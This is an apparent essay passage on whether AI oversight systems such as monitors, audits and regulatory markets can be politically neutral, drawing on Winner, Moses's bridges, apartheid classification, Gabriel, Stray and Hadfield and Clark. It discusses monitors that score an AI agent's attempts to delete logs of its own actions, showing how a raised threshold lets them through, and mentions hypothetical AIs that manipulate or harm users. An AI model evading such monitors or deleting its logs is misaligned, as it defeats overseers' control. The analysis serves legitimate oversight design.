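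The harvester was probably not the only cause. In 1964 the United States ended the bracero programme, which had brought Mexican labourers to American farms, and growers who could no longer hire them had a strong reason to mechanise. Some small farms might have closed anyway. But whatever set off the change, the harvester's price helps to explain why it favoured large growers.

California Rural Legal Assistance, representing farm workers and others, sued the university for spending public money on research that benefited a few private interests. The university replied that accepting this charge would mean giving up all research with any practical use. This objection has some force, because almost every useful invention helps some people more than others. Patten found neutrality of effect too demanding a standard for governments for the same reason. Winner answers that the harvester was part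 of a pattern. For decades, agricultural research at America's public universities had tended to serve large agricultural businesses. Such a pattern is less likely to be chance than a single case, so it is a reason to ask who chooses the research.

AI oversight could have a similar effect through its fixed costs. If a law required every developer to pay for a $5 million audit, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the audit, while a company with $10 million in revenue would spend half. The cost could drive the smaller company out of business even if the auditors treated both fairly. A regulator could reduce this effect by scaling the audit to the developer's size or the model's danger, just as engineers might have built a cheaper harvester.

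### Robert Moses's low bridges

Winner's most famous example rests on much weaker evidence. Robert Moses, who directed public works in New York for decades, built parkways to the parks and beaches of Long Island. According to Winner, Moses had some 200 overpasses on these roads built low, with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, to keep out buses, which were twelve feet tall. White families with cars could drive to the park at Jones Beach, but poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly used public transport, could not get there by parkway. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

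Winner took the story from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. *We Live in a Motorized Civilization* (Boeing, 2021) transcribes Moses's reply from that year, in which he called the book "full of mistakes" and said he had never been in charge of mass transit. Scholars of technology mostly believed Caro. By 1998, a citation index of journals listed 151 references to Winner's essay. The story changed as writers passed it on, and in one German version Moses was an architect and his parkways were the only way to reach the beaches.

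In *Do Politics have Artefacts?* (1999), the German sociologist Bernward Joerges found that Caro's account of the bridges rested on two interviews, both given decades after the event. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, said that Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, had measured one bridge at eleven feet and inferred the motive from the height. Shapiro's interview was therefore the only direct testimony about what Moses intended.

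Joerges considered Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel", but he also offered a more innocent explanation for the low bridges. American parkways were meant for recreation, and the authorities already banned buses and lorries from them. The only exception he found was the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Civil engineers told him that, given this ban and the good transport elsewhere on Long Island, raising the bridges would have cost a lot and served little purpose. Black New Yorkers could also reach the beaches by ordinary roads, yet Jones Beach remained largely white, which suggests that other things kept them away. In 1951 Moses blamed an 80-cent one-way fare for deterring low-income families.

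The other routes to the beach are a good reason to doubt that the bridges had much effect, but the ban on buses is a weaker reason to doubt Shapiro. A legislature can repeal a ban quickly, whereas raising 200 bridges would take years and a great deal of money. A planner who wanted to keep buses out permanently therefore had reason to build the bridges low even with a ban in place.

Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, replied that the story was a kind of urban legend that nobody could conclusively prove or debunk. They objected that Joerges was still arguing about Moses's intentions, as Winner had. On SIGCIS, a mailing list for historians of computing, one contributor recalled that some readers thought the reply shirked a researcher's duty to settle the question or keep quiet. Others valued it as a reminder of how rarely historians find conclusive evidence. Joerges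 (1999), in *Scams cannot be busted*, answered that he had never set out to prove Winner wrong and had carefully selected revisionist histories of Moses to support a theoretical argument.

In 2017 Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, systematically compared the bridges with others of their time, which nobody in this exchange had done. He had doubted the story, and he knew that early parkways excluded buses for reasons unrelated to race. According to History News Network's *Fact Check*, which reprints parts of a *Washington Post* investigation, he compared 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period and found that the clearances on Moses's road were substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives the eastbound average as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, with four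 bridges below eight feet. Campanella concluded that Shapiro seemed to have been right.

The historian Kenneth Jackson told the *Post* that "Caro is wrong", and that the landscape architect in charge of designing the bridges had attributed their height to cost. Campanella's measurements cannot rule this out, because saving money would also produce unusually low bridges, but they are evidence against Joerges's claim that Moses did nothing different from other parks commissioners. Given an insider's testimony, the measurements and the railway veto, Moses more likely than not wanted to exclude buses, though this is much less certain than Winner made it sound.

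Pete Buttigieg repeated the story while he was US transport secretary. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (2021) quotes the *Post*'s fact-checker, who advised him to keep to what historians cannot dispute. Gabriel and Ghazavi told the story as fact in the same year, but they also gave a better-documented example. Bill Hartsfield, a mayor of Atlanta, openly described the planned route of Interstate 20 as "the boundary between the white and Negro communities".

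If Shapiro misremembered, Winner loses his best-known evidence of a hidden motive. His general point that a structure's dimensions can exclude people still holds, since a twelve-foot bus will not fit under a nine-foot arch whatever the designer intended. His harvester example is also unaffected because it never depended on a motive.

Retellings of Caro's account often omit that buses needed permits to enter the state parks, and that groups of Black passengers who chartered buses found these permits very hard to get. The permit requirement may have kept more people off Jones Beach than the bridges did.

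### Race classification under apartheid

Officials can also build politics into the categories they use. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, scholars of information systems, studied classification as a kind of infrastructure, which people rarely notice while it works. They argued that every set of categories makes some distinctions easy to see and hides others. One of their main examples is apartheid South Africa, where the government had to assign everyone a race before it could enforce segregation.

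The Population Registration Act of 1950 required a national register that recorded every person as white, coloured or native. The law defined a white person as someone who obviously looked white or whom others generally accepted as white. A native was a member of an African "race or tribe", and anyone who was neither white nor native was coloured. Officials decided each person's category, and people who disagreed could appeal to a board, which might examine their skin and hair or ask who their friends were. Some families ended up with members in different categories.

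Other laws then relied on the register. A person's category determined where they could live, which schools they could attend, whom they could marry and whether they had to carry a pass to be in a city. Officials could enforce these laws just by reading an identity document, without holding any theory of race.

In 1966 officials reclassified Sandra Laing, a ten-year-old whose parents were both officially white, as coloured because of her appearance. She had to leave her whites-only school. The following year Parliament amended the law to give more weight to descent, and she was officially white again. Bowker and Star call the strain on people whose lives do not fit their official category "torque", after the twisting force.

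A more accurate population register would have helped the South African state enforce apartheid more thoroughly, but it would not have made the racial classification system neutral. In many cases there was no fact to record, because "generally accepted as white" described the neighbours' prejudices. Error rates are therefore a poor test of a classification system when its categories are in dispute.

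South Africa's racial categories were hard to separate in practice from the files, numbers and identity cards used to enforce them. For some years identity numbers contained digits that stood for race, so a bank or hospital that used the number for its own purposes was also using the government's categories. A defender of neutral infrastructure could answer that the categories were the rule set and the equipment was only the means of enforcing it. This is partly right, since a country could use the same equipment to pay pensions.

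Audits of AI systems depend on categories too. An auditor who investigates a monitor's failures needs a list of what counts as a failure. If the list includes insults and dangerous advice but not wrongly blocked answers, a monitor that blocks too much will look safe in the resulting statistics.

### When a design embodies a value

In *Can Technology Embody Values?* (2014), the Dutch philosophers of technology Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes argue against the view that values belong only to people. They hold that a design embodies a value if its designers made it for the sake of that value and it tends to promote the value when people use it properly. Their example is a sea dyke, which embodies safety because engineers design it to keep people safe and it does so when well maintained.

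The value that designers intend can differ from the value that a design embodies, and both can differ from what actually happens. A dyke that collapses because a government neglected it still embodied safety, though it did not keep people safe. A dyke designed so badly that it could never have held back the sea does not embody safety, even if its engineers intended it to.

Van de Poel and Kroes can answer Pitt without supposing that objects have minds, but their account covers less than Winner wanted. If Shapiro was right about the bridges, they embodied exclusion to the extent that they tended to keep people out, but if the designers were only saving money, the bridges did not embody it. The harvester does not embody the concentration of farming, because nobody designed it for that. Van de Poel and Kroes can treat the loss of 3,400 growers as a serious harm, but not as a value embodied in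 the machine.

Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) propose a different test in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, where they write that a critic of the neutrality thesis must show that a design gives good reason to expect its effects to fit a particular value. By that standard the harvester might not be neutral, since anyone who knew its price could have predicted which farms would gain. The two definitions roughly correspond to neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect. Much of the philosophical dispute over whether artefacts "have" values therefore arises because writers care about different kinds of neutrality.

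Swoboda and Lauwaert's main argument is about AI agents, systems that pursue goals without a person approving each step. Pitt defined a value as the endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates action, and concluded that a bridge cannot have one because it makes no decisions. An AI agent does make decisions by ranking the available options and acting on the ranking, which is the role values have in Pitt's theory. Swoboda and Lauwaert support this with results from text-based games, in which agents that developers had given an "artificial conscience" or a prompt with ethical instructions behaved more ethically than agents without them.

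Pitt could reply that ranking one thing above another does not mean endorsing it. A thermostat ranks 20 degrees above 15 in the sense that it turns on the heating, but nobody thinks it values warmth. Swoboda and Lauwaert define values by their function, so this reply will not persuade them, but it will satisfy anyone who thinks that holding a value requires a mind.

Even if they are right, their result does not count against the simple thesis. The developers chose the moral content and successfully added it to the agents, as someone who thinks values can be loaded later would expect. The experiments show that an agent stops being neutral once someone gives it values, but not whether the same methods would work equally well for a different conscience, such as one based on religious law.

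### The problem of selected cases

Winner wrote about McCormick's machines and the harvester because he was looking for technologies with political consequences, and apartheid is an extreme case. Such cases show that some technical systems carry politics, but not how many do. If scholars wrote only about systems that clearly favoured one side in a political dispute, their readers would find politics in every system they read about, whether 30 in 1,000 systems were like that or 900.

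Joerges asserted that one could show that designers' attempts at control had failed in almost any randomly chosen building or structure, but he did not draw a random sample. In a footnote he admitted that specific examples were "peculiarly difficult" to give.

Gabriel and Ghazavi avoid the question of how often technical systems carry politics by arguing that no technology used on a large scale is value-neutral, because each one makes some outcomes more likely and others less so. This is almost certainly true, but it is so general that it also applies to weather forecasts. No one can infer from it whether a particular monitor helps one side of a dispute, or by how much.

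A fairer study would select its cases before anyone knew how they turned out. Researchers could take every default setting in a widely used monitor, or every standard a committee adopted in one year, and ask who gained from each. They could also study systems whose makers tried hard to be neutral, as the designers of some internet standards did. Bowker and Star partly did this by including the International Classification of Diseases, which nobody created to oppress anyone. Its users still disagree about what it should do, because doctors want enough detail to describe a patient, while statisticians want categories that stay the same for decades. Disagreements like this may be more typical of AI oversight than what happened under apartheid.

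The historical cases are more useful as guides to where politics might enter. The harvester gives a reason to check what it costs to take part in an oversight system, and apartheid gives a reason to check who wrote the categories. Winner also argued that designers have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, because money, equipment and habit later make their choices hard to reverse. That warning fits software less well. *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* (Longo and Coeckelbergh, 2026) points out that social media algorithms, unlike a bridge, are constantly readjusted. An official could change a monitor's threshold in a minute, which makes mistakes easier to correct but harder to prove. Campanella could still measure Moses's bridges some ninety years after the parkway opened, but nobody can check a monitor's past threshold unless someone recorded it.

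## The case that neutrality is limited and has to be designed for

No monitor could treat every conceivable party alike in every conceivable dispute. People who take the middle view accept this, but argue that a system can be neutral among named parties over a named range of disputes, and that some designs achieve this better than others. An auditor cannot check a bare claim of neutrality, but could check a vendor's promise that its monitor misses the same share of forbidden answers about 1915 under the Cypriot rule as under the Turkish one, to within two percentage points.

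Fisher and colleagues argue that full political neutrality in AI is neither possible nor always desirable. They propose eight techniques for approximating it in single outputs, whole systems and the wider ecosystem.

### Value-open design

Gabriel reached his version of the middle view by doubting the simple thesis. He thought reinforcement learning was a natural fit for utilitarianism, since an engineer could use total reward to represent total happiness. Rights are harder to include, because a right forbids some acts even when they would increase the total.

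Suppose an agent earns 10 points for preventing a riot and loses 8 for framing an innocent person. If framing someone would prevent the riot, the agent gains 2 points by doing it. Engineers can raise the penalty to 100, but the agent will still frame someone if preventing the riot is worth 101 points. They can impose fixed limits instead, though Gabriel notes that they must specify these fully in advance and that agents tend to respect them only approximately.

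Because of these difficulties, Gabriel treats value-open design as a goal to work towards. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), he added that early design choices make some moral theories easier to follow later and others harder. He called these thoughts tentative, since nobody had really tried to build a complete utilitarian or Kantian agent. Language models have since weakened the example, because a customer can now write "never do this, whatever the benefit" in a policy, although developers still use rewards to train the model that reads it.

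A value-open system does not have to accept every value. Gabriel argues that governing a territory does not by itself give anyone the right to decide how people use AI there, and he thinks designers may need to build in limits against oppressive uses, even popular ones. A value-open monitor might therefore refuse some customers' policies, and someone would have to decide which policies it refuses.

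### Gabriel's three fair procedures

Gabriel argues that even a person who had discovered the true morality could not convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning alone. Building that morality into AI would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. He therefore looks for fair ways to choose principles and takes three from political philosophy.

One approach is to look for an "overlapping consensus", the philosopher John Rawls's term for agreement on a principle among people who have different reasons for it. Gabriel's main example is human rights, which some people support because they think life is sacred and others because they think such rights reduce harm. But the rights with the widest support, such as protection from violence, only rule things out and give an AI system little guidance on what to do. Agreement may also be only verbal. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on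 AI ethics that found agreement on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but substantial disagreement about what they meant. Companies had written more of the documents than any other group, and Africa and South America were underrepresented.

The disputes over 1915 show the same difficulty. Turkey and Switzerland had both accepted a right to free expression, but a court had to decide what the right required, and in the Swiss case the judges disagreed.

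Rawls also proposed the "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expects they would want AI to be safe and to leave room for human control, and perhaps to benefit the worst-off most. Someone who might turn out to be a minister or a journalist would probably also want a way to appeal when a monitor blocks an answer. The weakness is that nobody has agreed to these principles. A philosopher has to predict what people would choose, and others may predict something else.

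Gabriel's remaining procedure is to combine people's actual views, by adding up their preferences or by discussion and voting. Adding up preferences can fail even when everybody's own preferences are consistent. Suppose three groups vote on who should hear appeals against a monitor:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Court | Regulator | Company |
| B | Regulator | Company | Court |
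| C | Company | Court | Regulator |

Two of three groups prefer the court to the regulator, two prefer the regulator to the company, and two prefer the company to the court. Whichever option wins, a majority would prefer a different one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of turning individual rankings into a collective one violates at least one of a few mild conditions. Gabriel does not think this rules out voting, but it means whoever designs the vote may influence the result.

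Gabriel offers these procedures for choosing the principles that AI should follow, which belong to the rule set. On the middle view, designers also need them for the machinery, because whatever the rules say, someone has to decide whether appeals go to a court or a company.

### Keeping disputes apart

By then, engineers had developed a more practical version of the middle view for the internet. In *Tussle in Cyberspace*, Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues (2002) used "tussle" for the continuing contest between parties whose interests conflict, such as music fans who swap recordings and the companies that own the rights. They mainly advised engineers to let outcomes differ from place to place, because people will break or bypass a design that dictates one outcome. They also recommended giving the parties real choices and separating the functions people fight over from the rest.

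Internet domain names lack that separation. A domain name, such as the one in a company's web address, identifies a machine but can also express a trademark, so legal fights over trademarks became entangled with the system that computers use to find one another. Clark and colleagues thought that designers could have predicted this and used names that express trademarks for as little else as possible.

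A designer could make the same mistake with an AI monitor. Suppose it gives every output a single risk score from 0 to 1, and the operator blocks anything above 0.5. The score covers both forbidden speech and signs that an AI agent is trying to delete the logs of its own actions. Cypriot historians complain that the monitor keeps blocking their quotations, so the ministry raises the threshold to 0.8. The monitor now also lets through every attempt at log deletion that scores between 0.5 and 0.8, even though Cyprus and Turkey both want those attempts blocked.

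A better design would use two monitors, one for speech and one for log deletion, with separate scores and thresholds. Each government would control its own rule, examples, threshold and appeals for the speech monitor. The governments could share the log-deletion monitor and a tamper-proof record of which speech rule was in force on which day. Running two monitors costs more, but Clark and colleagues expected that a technically less efficient design might sometimes contain disputes better.

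Clark and colleagues also discussed firewalls, which, like monitors, block traffic according to rules somebody has set. They saw no single answer to who should be in charge when users and network administrators both want to set those rules. They suggested that users might at least be able to download and read the rules that affect them, but they knew of no obvious way to enforce this, which made it "a courtesy, not a real requirement". A ministry could likewise refuse to publish its monitor's policy, even if the vendor had made publishing it easy.

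Clark and colleagues wrote that there is "no such thing as value-neutral design", because the available mechanisms limit the policies that people can choose. They cited the work on Hydra for the old principle of separating mechanism from policy, which they judged too simple but still useful, since even a partial separation keeps some parts of a system out of the conflict. They admitted that their preference for giving users choices could look like a bias towards the "little guy", but argued that choice is a basic tool for dealing with conflict.

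Letting outcomes vary between countries works best when the effects stay within each country. Cyprus can accept a different speech rule in Turkey, but if Turkey tolerated AI agents that deleted their logs, and one of them attacked foreign computers, Cypriots could suffer too. The two countries would then need a common minimum, and a government that disliked it could not simply opt out. People can also disagree about which module covers an issue. For example, an official who believes that talk of genocide endangers public order will want it covered by the safety module rather than the speech module.

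### Maximum equal approval

A designer who wants to get closer to neutrality needs a way to measure it. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposes one for chatbots in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). Stray defines the neutral answer to a controversial question as the one with "maximum equal approval". Researchers ask people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their view and look for the highest level of approval that all sides can reach together.

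In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with 7,434 Americans, using 20 political issues from abortion to school vouchers. Each participant stated a position on four of the issues and rated one AI response on each, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers converted agreement with "I approve of this AI response" into a score from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). The table gives averages over all 20 issues for five of the eight types of response.

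| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

To find the neutral response, the method first discards any response if another did better with one side and no worse with the other. This removes Grok's default, because both sides preferred the balanced response, which had a short paragraph for each side and a sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement. The method then picks the remaining response with the smallest gap between the two sides, which is the balanced one. When applied to each issue separately, it picked the balanced response on 60% of them.

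On average, each side's approval of the balanced response was only 0.06 lower than its approval of a response that argued its own case. But the drop reached 26% among conservatives on abortion, and one participant objected to the balanced response on school vouchers because "there are not two sides". Stray had earlier guessed that on a question as divisive as whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, the best answer might win only 20% approval from each side, which would still count as neutral on this definition.

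Stray and colleagues deliberately chose disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than disputes about facts. The argument about 1915 involves both. A balanced answer might break Cyprus's rules by presenting the case for denial, and Turkey's by using the word "genocide".

The method measures a model's answers, so applying it to infrastructure would take further work. Researchers could show each party a rule and a sample of a monitor's verdicts under it, and ask whether the monitor had applied the rule fairly. They would have to include blocked answers, which users normally don't see, and repeat the survey for each design under consideration. They would need to ask separately about who may change the rules and hear appeals, because people could approve of every verdict in the sample and still object to the ministry's power over the system.

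People would also have a reason to lie if the survey decided which monitor their country used. Suppose 70% of each side honestly approves of design A, while 80% of the first side and 60% of the second approve of design B. The method chooses A. If enough people on the first side pretend to dislike A that its approval there falls to 40%, A's gap grows to 30 points. B's gap is only 20, so the method now chooses B, the design they wanted. Participants in the American study had no such incentive.

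### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, propose an institution that would separate the bodies that set goals from those that build the machinery to meet them. They start from two failures of present regulation. Governments struggle to turn aims such as fairness into technical requirements, so they leave the details to private standards bodies, which do not answer to voters. That lack of accountability mattered little in 1836, when the private Franklin Institute developed safety standards for steamboat boilers, because everyone agreed on the goal of preventing explosions. There is no similar agreement about when an algorithm discriminates.

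Under their proposal, a government sets the outcome it requires, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods can achieve it. Every AI company in the field must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and can switch. The government audits the results and can withdraw a licence. Private regulators therefore compete on cost and efficiency, while the licence is supposed to stop them from competing by being lenient.

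In one of Hadfield and Clark's imagined examples, seven private regulators check whether facial recognition treats demographic groups alike. Three inspect the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one has jury-like panels judge sample cases. Canada licenses all seven. Japan does not trust the jury method and licenses the other six. The United Arab Emirates is not satisfied with checks on the training data, so it licenses only the statistical testers and the one that uses juries. A company that hires one of the statistical testers can sell in all three countries, even if each country has set its own demographic targets.

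The example partly supports the division between goals and machinery, since governments with different goals would use the same inspectors. But the imagined governments also disagree about which methods to trust, which is a disagreement about machinery. The proposal only moves that disagreement to each government's decision about whom to license.

In Hadfield and Clark's example of biological weapons, the government would require testing that "warrants high confidence" that terrorists could not use a model to help make certain toxins. Legislators would set that goal, but an expert group in the licensing agency would decide what counts as high confidence, and therefore how much risk the public has to bear.

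More precise goals would leave the experts less to decide, but would make conflicts between the goals more visible. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that more concrete rules expose more tension between their aims, and that regulators often cannot meet all of those aims together. Suppose a government requires a monitor to miss no more than 5% of forbidden answers and wrongly block no more than 5% of permitted ones. If the best monitor can meet either target only by reaching 12% on the other, the private regulator will have to choose between censoring too much and too little unless the government does.

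On balance, regulatory markets move the division more than they defend it, because they shift value judgments from companies and standards committees to an agency that answers to a government. This is an improvement for people who mainly object that nobody elected the standards committees, but it does not make the judgments neutral. Whether it is an improvement also depends on the government. Hadfield and Clark point out that the United States and China could each license regulators that meet its own goals, so the scheme could treat the two states equally without protecting the citizens of either.

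The scheme could also fail in more ordinary ways. Private regulators would sell their services to the companies they regulate. Hadfield and Clark compare them with the credit rating agencies that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Those agencies had no formal government oversight and were largely safe from liability for their errors. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models such a market, raises the possibility that AI companies would buy the new regulators. Companies might also pressure governments. In the facial recognition example, a company that had hired the jury-based regulator could lobby Japan to license that regulator as well. Japan would keep the legal right to refuse, but a country with a small market might find that right hard to use.

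### Who chooses the parties and the disputes

Whether a monitor counts as neutral depends on who chooses the parties it is tested against. A monitor with equal error rates for the Cypriot and Turkish governments may pass if they are the only parties, but it may fail if each government's dissidents are also included.

Stray calls choosing which groups to include perhaps the hardest part of maximum equal approval. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, but thinks a survey can handle only perhaps three to five groups. An adversary could also make a fringe view look more popular than it is. No fixed list of groups would work for every issue. In the American study, opinions on labour unions and the death penalty hardly followed the usual divide between liberals and conservatives.

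Gabriel's procedures have the same problem, as he acknowledges. Before a vote on principles for AI, somebody must decide whether individuals or states will vote, and holding another vote to decide that would raise the same question. Cyprus would count as much as Turkey if states voted, but Turkey's much larger population could outvote it every time if individuals did.

The objection is correct, and no method of measurement avoids it. But it doesn't follow that all designs are equally partial. If a vendor publishes its list of parties, anyone left off can challenge the omission. Researchers can also repeat a comparison with different lists. If one monitor does better than another whether the list contains two governments or five groups of citizens, its advantage does not depend on who drew up the list. If the ranking changes, buyers learn which choice of parties the vendor's claim relies on.

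### Legitimacy without neutrality

A fair procedure can also produce a result that is not neutral. Cyprus's parliament was entitled to pass its law on genocide denial, yet the law takes one side of the dispute. Gabriel values democratic procedures partly because they confer legitimacy. People have actively endorsed the result, which gives them a reason to accept it that a good argument alone would not. This reason also applies to people who lost the vote, even though the result favours the winners.

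A critic could therefore say that people who hold the middle view want legitimacy and should stop calling it neutrality. This criticism has some merit. Hadfield and Clark's case for regulatory markets is mostly about who should be accountable for value judgments, and it would hold without the word "neutral". Stray and colleagues say that neutrality exists to keep both sides' trust, and accept that a mediator with close ties to a conflict can sometimes be effective without being neutral.

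An oversight system can be impartial without public authorisation, and public authorisation doesn't make it impartial. A company could build a monitor that applied rival rules equally well, and citizens could still object that nobody had authorised the company to judge their speech. An elected government could lawfully choose a monitor that worked much better against its opponents than against its supporters, and the opponents would still have a fair complaint.

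Legitimacy also depends on a procedure that the people concerned accept, and rivals often have no such procedure. Cyprus and Turkey have no common parliament to choose a monitor for both. A Cypriot vote for a monitor would give a Turkish official no reason to trust it, but the official might trust one that had passed the same tests under both countries' rules.

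## Whether oversight can be specified without value judgments

An official who trusts a monitor because it passed tests under both countries' rules also trusts the people who designed the tests, who had to decide what counts as a failure and how many failures are acceptable. If nobody can make such decisions without taking sides on contested values, the infrastructure lacks neutrality of justification, even if it treats Cyprus and Turkey equally. Armstrong thinks this difficulty arises even with the most basic requirement, that an AI system be safe.

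### Whether "safe" has a meaning without values

Armstrong was answering people who hoped to build a safe AI first, use the strawberry task to prove they had succeeded, and give it human values later. A very capable AI cannot avoid affecting the world, if only because it orders supplies or because people know it exists. Its makers therefore want it to avoid large or dangerous effects, and Armstrong argues that no physical measurement can identify these. In his example, an AI notices that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, this effect is far larger than killing every human, so an AI trying to minimise its impact on this measure might kill everyone to restore the balance.

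Armstrong added that people are indifferent to some very large effects, such as chaotic changes in the weather. Another participant in the discussion replied that people do care about the weather but cannot control it. If an AI could foresee that running a fan would steer a hurricane towards a city, it would have to treat the fan as dangerous. This reply strengthens Armstrong's case, because the better an AI is at prediction, the more of its choices involve something people care about.

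Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, accepted that any realistic safe system would contain some information about human values, but he thought this a weak conclusion, since even GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, contained a great deal. He denied that engineers must therefore build in all human values. He said an AI could act like a well-motivated personal assistant, who knows enough to avoid obvious mistakes and asks about the rest. Armstrong raised the case of an AI whose actions would determine which of two new AI designs people adopted, with unpredictable results either way. Shah answered that the AI should explain both possibilities to its user and let the user decide. If the user's answer depended on the order of the questions, the AI should ask how the user wanted to be asked.

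Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the philosophy of AI, offered cases in which asking might not be enough. In one, a friend sends the user a new moral argument, and the user's AI suspects that a hostile AI has manipulated the friend. Shah said the AI should explain its suspicion and follow the user's decision, and could point out that persuasive counterarguments exist. Dai replied that people are also vulnerable to bad counterarguments, so an AI that supplied them could do as much harm as the message. He predicted that cautious people would stop reading one another's arguments, while the rest would come to believe whatever the most persuasive AI promoted.

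In another of Dai's cases, a user asks for help becoming more faithful to a religion or cause, so that their values can never change. Shah thought it would be fine to help, perhaps after a warning, since little harm would follow if only a few people did this. Dai expected many more to do it, because groups reward displays of loyalty.

Shah then clarified that the original claim covered only failures caused by an AI's ignorance of what people want, such as an AI injecting its user with heroin because it predicts that the user will then want more. Dai's cases mostly concern people who do not know what they want or are being manipulated by others. They also disagreed about priorities. Shah guessed, with numbers he called "very fake", that if nobody worked on either problem, misaligned AI was about 100 times as likely as AI persuasion to cause an existential catastrophe. Dai put the ratio between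 one and five.

Armstrong's argument shows that "safe" has no purely physical definition, but not that the necessary values are contested. Cyprus and Turkey would both forbid the heroin injection and the destruction of humanity, so Shah's reply leaves room for safety tools that rivals could share. But it gives no neutral answer to Dai's case about religion. A devout parent and a liberal teacher could disagree about whether an AI should help someone make their faith unshakeable, and the AI takes a side whether it helps or refuses. Asking the user does not avoid this, because the dispute is partly about whether the user's present wishes should settle the matter.

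Shah's assistant also has only one employer. A monitor covering a whole country must act for people who would answer its questions differently, so somebody must decide which of them it asks.

### Which harms count

One way to avoid contested values would be to limit safety to harms that everyone opposes. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power did roughly this for decades by trying to reduce physical harm to people and property to an acceptable level. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns et al., 2025) calls physical harm an "uncontroversial, politically neutral focal point" for regulation and notes that it is easier to observe and measure than most other kinds of harm.

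They nonetheless want AI safety assessments to include psychological harm, such as the effects of manipulation by a chatbot. They would leave out "systemic" harms, including discrimination and damage to democracy, because existing safety methods cannot handle them and the list of undesirable outcomes would have no clear end. The British government's AI Safety Institute, by contrast, counted bias, discrimination and influence on democracy as relevant to safety.

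Almost everyone agrees that physical harm is bad, but this does not settle whether a safety test should cover other harms too. Fearnley and colleagues have a practical reason for excluding discrimination, and someone could accept it without taking a particular view of equality, so the justification for the exclusion could be neutral. Its effects would still be uneven, because a system could pass the safety test while unfairly rejecting job applicants from one ethnic group. A regulator could reduce the problem by calling it a test of physical and psychological harm instead of a test of safety, and by leaving discrimination to another body with the power to act on it.

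### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas on the risk of error

People who agree on which harms count can still disagree about how much evidence of harm is enough. In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this makes value judgments an unavoidable part of science. No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis, so a scientist must decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people would demand more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk".

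The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Jeffrey pointed out that one hypothesis may bear on many decisions. Someone deciding whether to use a batch of polio vaccine should require more confidence in its safety if it is for children than for animals. A scientist who declared the batch safe, rather than reporting how probable that was, would have to guess how serious a mistake would be.

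Rudner had anticipated this argument. To report a probability of 95%, a scientist must first accept the hypothesis that 95% is the right figure, and that hypothesis could be wrong. A follower of Jeffrey can answer that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a statement about it. This answer works better for an individual scientist than for a software company. A company that releases a monitor has decided that the monitor's scores are accurate enough to sell, and it had to stop testing at some point.

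In 2000, the philosopher Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to choices scientists make before they have a hypothesis to accept. One of her examples was a 1978 study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours, and others who re-examined the same slides in 1980 and 1990 reached different counts. Some slides were borderline, and calling them all tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous, while calling them all harmless makes it look safer. Any probability calculated from the counts depends on those decisions.

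Douglas argues that values may properly affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but may not take the place of evidence. The same distinction applies to monitors. A government that fears an attack on its power grid could reasonably tell a monitor to flag suspicious actions on weaker evidence, but not to give the same action a higher score when an opposition newspaper's AI agent performs it.

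### Whether a monitor can leave the decision to others

A monitored live system must block each action or let it through, often within a fraction of a second, so it cannot withhold a decision as Jeffrey's scientist can. But the vendor can supply a monitor that only estimates the probability that an action is harmful, and leave the operator to choose the threshold above which the system blocks it.

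Suppose that missing a harmful action causes a loss of *m* and blocking a harmless one causes a loss of *f*. If the probability of harm is *p*, letting the action through has an expected loss of *pm*, and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*f*. Blocking is better when *pm* > (1 − *p*)*f*, or equivalently when *p* > *f*/(*f* + *m*). An operator who thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore block any action with a probability of harm above 1/21, or about 4.8%. For an operator who thinks a miss is 450 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.2%. Both could use the same monitor, and the vendor doesn't need to know either ratio.

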